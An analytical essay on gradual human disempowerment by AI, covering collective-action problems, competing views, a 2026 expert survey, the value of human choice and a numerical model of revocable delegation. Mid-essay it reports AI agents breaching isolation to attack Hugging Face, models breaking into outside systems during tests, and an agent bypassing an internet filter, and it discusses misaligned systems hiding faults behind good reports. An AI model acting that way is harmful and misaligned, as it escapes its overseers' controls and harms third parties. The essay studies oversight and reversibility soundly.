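A warning may not help if the problem is that everyone acts separately. Suppose 1,000 people each own a farm, and a company that builds data centres offers each owner 50,000 more than the farm is worth to them. Every sale drives up the price of food and water, which costs each of the 1,000 owners 100. An owner who sells alone gains 49,900. If all of them sell, each gains 50,000 but loses 100,000. A truthful adviser can explain this to an owner, but it must also tell them that they will be better off selling, no matter what the others do.

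Besides warning, the advisers could draft a contract in which every owner promises not to sell, find out who would sign it, and check that nobody cheats. Davidson expects AI to make such agreements much easier, which seems plausible.

The reply is that companies and states have their own aims and advisers. The data-centre company's adviser could be just as capable and have far more computing power. Without lying, it could recommend a bonus for the first 50 owners to sell, or a campaign for a law that made the contract void. A state's adviser could truthfully tell officials that they can safely ignore a protest. Everyone can learn from truthful advice what they can get away with, so it helps those who already have power at least as much as those who don't.

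This reply doesn't fully defeat the objection. Companies and states act through people, and a director whose children live near the farms might listen to a warning. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. If most people get good delegates while they still have votes and money, they will be in a much better position than if they get delegates only after losing both.

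People would also have to want the truth. When Davidson tries to construct the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that tells them their choices are fine, so companies sell it. People who freely deploy AI get ahead and come to believe that it's acceptable for the systems to spend resources on things of no value to anyone. A minority still buys truthful AI and warns the others, who take the warnings as an attack on their status. Those who refuse to join in own a smaller share of the economy each year.

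Davidson finds this more convincing than he had expected. Part of it has some support, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. But ignoring a warning that your family will lose everything is different from disliking a correction in a chat, and nobody has measured how people respond to such a warning.

### AI as a normal technology

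In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the premise, shared by Davidson and by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI will come to run most of the world's affairs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, because organisations and laws change slowly and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

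Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's ability from its power. A system may be very good at planning, but it can spend money only if someone gives it access to an account. Engineers can limit what it has access to, monitor it, and build in switches that shut it off, as they do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They think companies have good reason to pay for this work, because uncontrollable systems are bad for business.

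The evidence on adoption fits their view reasonably well, with 22% of American firms using AI in 2026. But slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe could also take decades. The two sides disagree about whether the people who supervise AI will still have influence at the end of that process. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold in little more than a year, even though the company had strong reasons to want good code.

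An incident in July 2026 is another reason to be less confident in ordinary controls. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

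Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is how people learn to control any new technology. Early steam boilers exploded, and engineers and inspectors made them safer. OpenAI contained the agents, and outside investigators published what had gone wrong. This is a good answer as long as accidents remain small enough to survive and visible enough to notice, but a gradual loss of influence may be harder to notice than a boiler explosion.

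### Resistance and the pauses of 2026

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens each loss but none that slows the process. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, because people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change direction.

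People also act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička argues that the belief that powerful AI is coming could likewise cause upheaval before the AI arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in the development of AI. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

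In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Jedlička is saying that resistance weakens the links. If each lost point of influence provokes enough opposition to cut the further loss it causes from 0.9 of a point to 0.5, the original loss of 10 points grows to 20 points instead of 100. He doesn't estimate the effect either, and he describes his historical comparisons as mainly illustrative. Conflict could also speed AI up, for instance if governments that fear each other automate their armies. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily".

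Events in 2026 give his objection some support. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

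On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later that month an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing involving tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

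These decisions cost money, and companies made them while their competitors carried on. That is evidence against the idea that no developer can ever afford to stop. But the August pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new model within days of OpenAI's second pause. It's too early to know whether the companies that held back will lose customers.

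The people who resisted by slowing AI down were executives, and nobody outside their companies could have made them pause or can stop them from resuming. Davidson expects a few leaders to be able to coordinate, and Amodei and Altman did agree in public within days. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

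More importantly, the companies paused because agents had broken into computer systems, not because AI was replacing loan officers or writing too much of what people read. A gradual loss of influence may never produce an incident like that, so the pauses are only weak evidence that people would resist such a loss.

Smaller acts of resistance come closer to what Jedlička has in mind. California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, the US government sued RealPage over its rent software, and the Association for Human Mathematics urged its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. In each case people objected to losing influence over something they cared about, without waiting for an accident. The results are modest so far, but they show that people are opposing the process while they still have courts, votes and skills to use against it.

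### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, including the loss of human agency. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and about four in five of the experts completed all three.

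The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 of them chose to rate loss of human agency. The survey defined this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their lives or become mentally weaker. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

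The experts made their estimates twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Loss of human agency wasn't among the five most severe risks if things carried on as usual. With the extra efforts, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Loss of agency wasn't one of those five, so the experts' average for it was between about 5% and 10%.

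The experts were more worried about the concentration of power and wealth, which they gave an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if things carried on as usual, and 11% with the extra efforts. Davidson would expect this order, but the comparison is rough. Only 80 experts said they knew about power concentration, and they weren't all the same people who rated loss of agency. Neither definition requires everyone to lose power permanently, and five years is a short time for a process that might take decades. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may find it easier to picture an attack than a gradual social change, and so may have rated the attack as worse.

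The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to worry about it, and specialists often give extreme events higher odds than the best general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

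An average can also hide a wide spread. The average is 7% if 100 experts all say 7%, but also if 90 say 2% and ten say 52%. Across the survey, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They came much closer to agreeing that users and the public were highly vulnerable to most of the risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for dealing with them.

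The written comments on loss of agency suggest the experts weren't all thinking of the same thing. One gave severe harm a 10% chance because of suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support. Another gave catastrophe a 10% chance, or 5% with the extra efforts, and named gradual disempowerment. That expert held users mainly responsible, while another blamed developers, who decide how much freedom a system leaves its users. A further expert imagined society depending too heavily on millions of agents to switch them off, and compared releasing them to releasing an invasive species. This expert thought people would largely neglect the danger over the next five years, which might be their last chance to avoid the worst.

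## Whether handing decisions to a better decider is a loss

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the loss of human agency on a scale from negligible harm to catastrophe, so experts who thought it might benefit people could not give that answer. But people are often better off when they give up control, as when a woman who has been drinking hands her car keys to a sober friend.

### The argument for handover

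Davidson complains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. People are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he writes, and aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. It might even give people more effective control by handling problems they would handle badly. So he thinks it could be a grave mistake for people to keep making the decisions. He would find it reasonable for governments to regard human decision-making as an inefficiency, and he compares this to not letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

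The record of human officials gives him some support. Dutch officials gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew, and Australian officials sent unlawful debt notices for years even though government lawyers had advised against the method. Software that reliably paid people what the law entitled them to would have served the girl and the people who received the notices better.

The argument depends on the word "aligned", which Davidson accepts must mean more than not trying to kill everyone. He cares that decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted, whoever makes them. But these two standards can conflict. A smoker may still want cigarettes after thinking it over, even though they are bad for him. A system that decides for him must either overrule him or order something that harms him. Somebody has to choose between the standards before the handover, and that choice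 is a matter of judgment in the economists' sense.

The comparison with a ten-year-old also makes Davidson's case look stronger than it is. Parents decide for a child for some years while preparing her to take over, but Davidson's argument includes no point at which people would get the decisions back. Adults would also have to work out whether an AI system is aligned, using the same faulty judgment that made handover attractive, whereas a child doesn't have to pick her parents.

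### Control over other people

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that whether more control is better depends on who controls whom or what, though people who warn about losing control of AI usually assume that it is. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, but controlling another adult is bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Direct control can also be dangerous. A self-driving car may cause a crash if it immediately obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway.

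Nyholm suggests that people who pursue their own goals through an AI system can regard it as an extension of themselves. Controlling it is then a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and crashing a car. He is more troubled by robots that look and behave like people. He doubts they will ever have minds, but thinks complete control over one would symbolise control over a person, while having no control over it might be unsafe. His solution is mostly to avoid building such robots.

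Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable, as Chin and colleagues note. Complete control would defeat the purpose, because a system that needed directing in every detail would save no work. Considerable control over another person is not always wrong either. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class, though she may not choose his friends. This deals with most of the dilemma, but someone still has to set the limits of control over a robot that resembles a person.

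Nyholm's question about who controls whom also applies to ordinary office work. A benefits officer who decides a widow's case has control over someone else's life. If software takes over the decision, the officer loses that control, but the widow loses nothing unless the software decides worse or is harder to challenge. The officer has no claim to keep power over strangers just because she is human. Any good reason for keeping people in control must therefore be based on the interests of the people the decision affects.

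### If the machine decided perfectly

People may want human control because it gets them good results, or because it protects them when something goes wrong. They may also think only certain people have the right to decide for them, or they may want to lead their own lives. We can test how far these reasons depend on machines being imperfect by imagining a machine that always makes the decision that serves people best.

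Such a machine would remove the case for human control as a means to good results. In *The Significance of Choice*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1988) says he wants to order for himself in a restaurant because he is more likely to get a meal he likes. This reason holds only under the right conditions (he might be drunk) and only if no other way of choosing would work better. If he doesn't know the cuisine and his friend does, he may eat better if the friend orders, and he would always eat better if a perfect machine ordered.

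Even if a machine never made mistakes, people would still need insurance against them unless they knew it never would, and a long run of good decisions can't prove that.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that knowledge mattered for authority too. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. His answer, as Owens puts it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that you may be more likely to do what you ought to if someone else decides for you. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's three conditions. Following the authority must help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on yourself would. Acting on those reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for yourself. And the authority must base its orders on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

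A machine that set drug doses in a hospital could meet these conditions, because patients care far more about getting the right dose than about choosing it. It would fail the last condition, even if it never harmed anyone, if it got the doses right through a coincidence in its data, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

In 2006 Raz added that people must be able to find out, by an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter, that an authority is legitimate. On that view, a perfect machine has no authority over people who can't tell it from one that has been lucky. Kirby shows that other parts of Raz's work support the opposite conclusion, particularly his view that a government may act on true beliefs about the good that its citizens don't share. The 2006 requirement is the safer guide for people deciding whether to hand power to a machine, since they can't act on a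 fact that nobody can establish.

Other philosophers deny that good decisions are enough for legitimacy. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that to justify power we need to know who may use it and how, as well as what it may be used for. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If a machine set a town's taxes at the level its residents would have agreed on after a long debate, they might have no complaint about the amount and still ask who gave the machine the right to tax them.

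The residents could vote to give the machine that right, as long as they could later take it back. So legitimacy requires people to settle who decides, but it may not require them to make each decision. Danaher, who worries about government by algorithm, would still want them to understand the decisions and take part in them.

A vote or a click doesn't always make an outcome legitimate. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon argues that legitimacy depends mainly on whether a person had a choice under good enough conditions. A gym that is closing may give away the shoes in someone's locker if it warned him in time, even if he forgot. But if the small print of a software update assigned half his income to Bill Gates, clicking "agree" wouldn't bind him. Conditions have to be better when more is at stake. If a country permanently handed its government to a machine, people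 born later would live under it without ever having had the choice.

The wish to lead one's own life is the reason for people to keep making decisions themselves that depends least on machines making mistakes. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. A present he chose shows how well he remembers what she likes and how much trouble he took. A perfect machine could pick a better present, but that present wouldn't show either of these things. He wants even more strongly to choose his own career and way of life.

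He also describes a symbolic value of choice. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers choose their clothes, because others their age choose their own. Perfect machines might remove this value. If a machine chose everybody's clothes, having one's clothes chosen would no longer suggest incompetence.

For some personal choices, there may be no perfect decision to find. Raz called autonomous people "part creators of their own moral world". A woman who decides to become a cellist gains reasons to practise, to move to a city with an orchestra and to care about Bach, which she wouldn't have had if she had gone into medicine. If her commitment is what makes the cello right for her, a machine can't discover beforehand that it is right. It might predict that she would be happier as a cellist, but that wouldn't show that the cello was right for her. This argument is open to question because *Revisiting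 Raz on Autonomy* finds Raz unclear about how people create reasons. The same chapter rejects his claim that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. If he were right, a machine could take away all of someone's bad options without her losing anything of value.

People are not always better off with more choices. Scanlon would rather not have to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her children will live, and Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if the doctor had chosen. Many decisions also express nothing about the person they affect. A borrower wants her credit score to be right, and having a human calculate it doesn't give her a fuller life. The wish to lead one's own life is a strong reason for people to make their own decisions about work, friends and family, but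 a weak reason to have humans rather than machines decide on loans.

### Fifty years with and without a way back

Real machines make mistakes, so insurance matters a great deal in practice. In an illustration with invented numbers, a human decider produces results worth 0.85 a year, or 42.5 over 50 years. An AI system produces results worth 0.95 a year, but each year there is a 2% chance that its aims go wrong, after which it produces nothing.

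If nobody can remove the faulty system, it produces 0.95 in a given year only if nothing has gone wrong up to then. The expected total is

0.95 × (0.98 + 0.98² + ... + 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 29.6

If people repair or replace it after one bad year, each year has a 98% chance of being good, and the expected total is

50 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 46.6

So the same system is much worse than the human decider in one case and clearly better in the other. The table shows the results for other chances of a fault. The human total is always 42.5.

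| Chance of a fault each year | AI that nobody can remove | AI repaired after one bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| 0.5% | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| 1% | 37.1 | 47.0 |
| 2% | 29.6 | 46.6 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 45.1 |
| 12% | 7.0 | 41.8 |

The AI that nobody can remove does better than the human only if the yearly chance of a fault is below about 0.44%. If a fault is repaired after a year, the AI does better as long as that chance is below about 10.5%.

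People would also need far less evidence before trying the repairable system. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.44%, they would need about 675 years of operation without a fault, compared with about 27 years for a risk below 10.5%. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait only if the copies failed independently, and copies of one model probably share hidden faults.

The permanent handover can be more tempting than its average result suggests. There is a 36% chance that no fault occurs in 50 years. In that case, the AI produces 47.5, and the people who argued for keeping a way to reverse the handover seem to have wasted money.

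Most importantly, the model leaves out whether anyone would notice the fault. A system whose aims have gone wrong might produce reports that look as good as ever. If the yearly risk is 2% and each fault lasts about six years before somebody finds and repairs it, the AI's advantage over the human disappears. If each fault lasts ten years, the AI's expected total is about 40. Davidson thinks people can correct gradual problems as they emerge, but to do that they have to notice them.

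Another assumption in the model is that a faulty system produces nothing, but it might do harm. With a 2% risk and repair after a year, the expected rate is one bad year in 50. The AI remains the better choice unless the damage in that year exceeds about 4, the value of nearly five years of human decisions. Using the AI seems a reasonable risk for a benefits agency, but it may not be for a system that controls weapons.

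The comparison is also generous to the human decider, because people's aims go wrong too and a dictator can be as hard to remove as any machine. The totals count only results, so they leave out legitimacy and people's wish to lead their own lives.

### What keeps a delegation revocable

The higher total depends on people really being able to replace the system within a year. Nyholm's dimensions of control include being able to monitor something, intervene in it and stop it, and he notes that different people may have these abilities. In a bank, an analyst might notice that the lending software has gone wrong, a programmer might know how to shut it down, and only a director might be allowed to order the shutdown. If the analyst doesn't know whom to tell, the software keeps running.

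The bank also needs enough people to do the work without the software. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a day and has kept ten officers, who can each assess 20 a day. After five days without the software, 4,000 applications are waiting. Ten officers who have kept up their skills may be enough to discover a fault in the software, but they are too few to replace it.

The bank therefore needs a working alternative as well, such as an older model, a second supplier or a simple rule that approves only the safest applicants. A second product is little help if it is built on the same underlying model and has gone wrong in the same way. The bank also can't switch quickly if only its present supplier can read its records. Any backup must also work in bad conditions. Nyholm calls control robust if it holds in a wide range of circumstances, as a skilled driver's does in snow. A switch that works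 in normal times may fail during a financial crisis, when other banks want the same supplier.

People who have a good alternative to an AI may not need to understand or correct it. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity can keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A city that can't fix the software running its food deliveries still controls its food supply if it can switch suppliers before the shops run out.

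Finally, somebody must have the authority to make the change without first proving that the system is faulty. In the illustration, suppose people can take over for a year and produce their usual 0.85. They should do so whenever they think there is more than a 10.5% chance that the AI has gone wrong. At that threshold, almost nine in ten takeovers will be false alarms, but a false alarm loses only 0.10, while leaving a faulty system in place for a year loses 0.85. A manager who has to be certain, or whose superiors blame her for every false alarm, will wait much too long.

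Authority to stop a system on slight suspicion is also open to abuse. A minister could use it to remove software that keeps awarding contracts to the best bidder instead of his friends. A government could require him to publish his reasons, and could restore the system automatically after a fixed period unless someone finds a fault.

Staff, backups and drills cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In the illustration, they are worth having if they cost less than about 0.08 a year. Above that, it would be better to leave the decisions with people. A competitor that goes without them will get better results until its first fault, so a company may find it hard to keep paying for them unless the law makes its rivals pay too.
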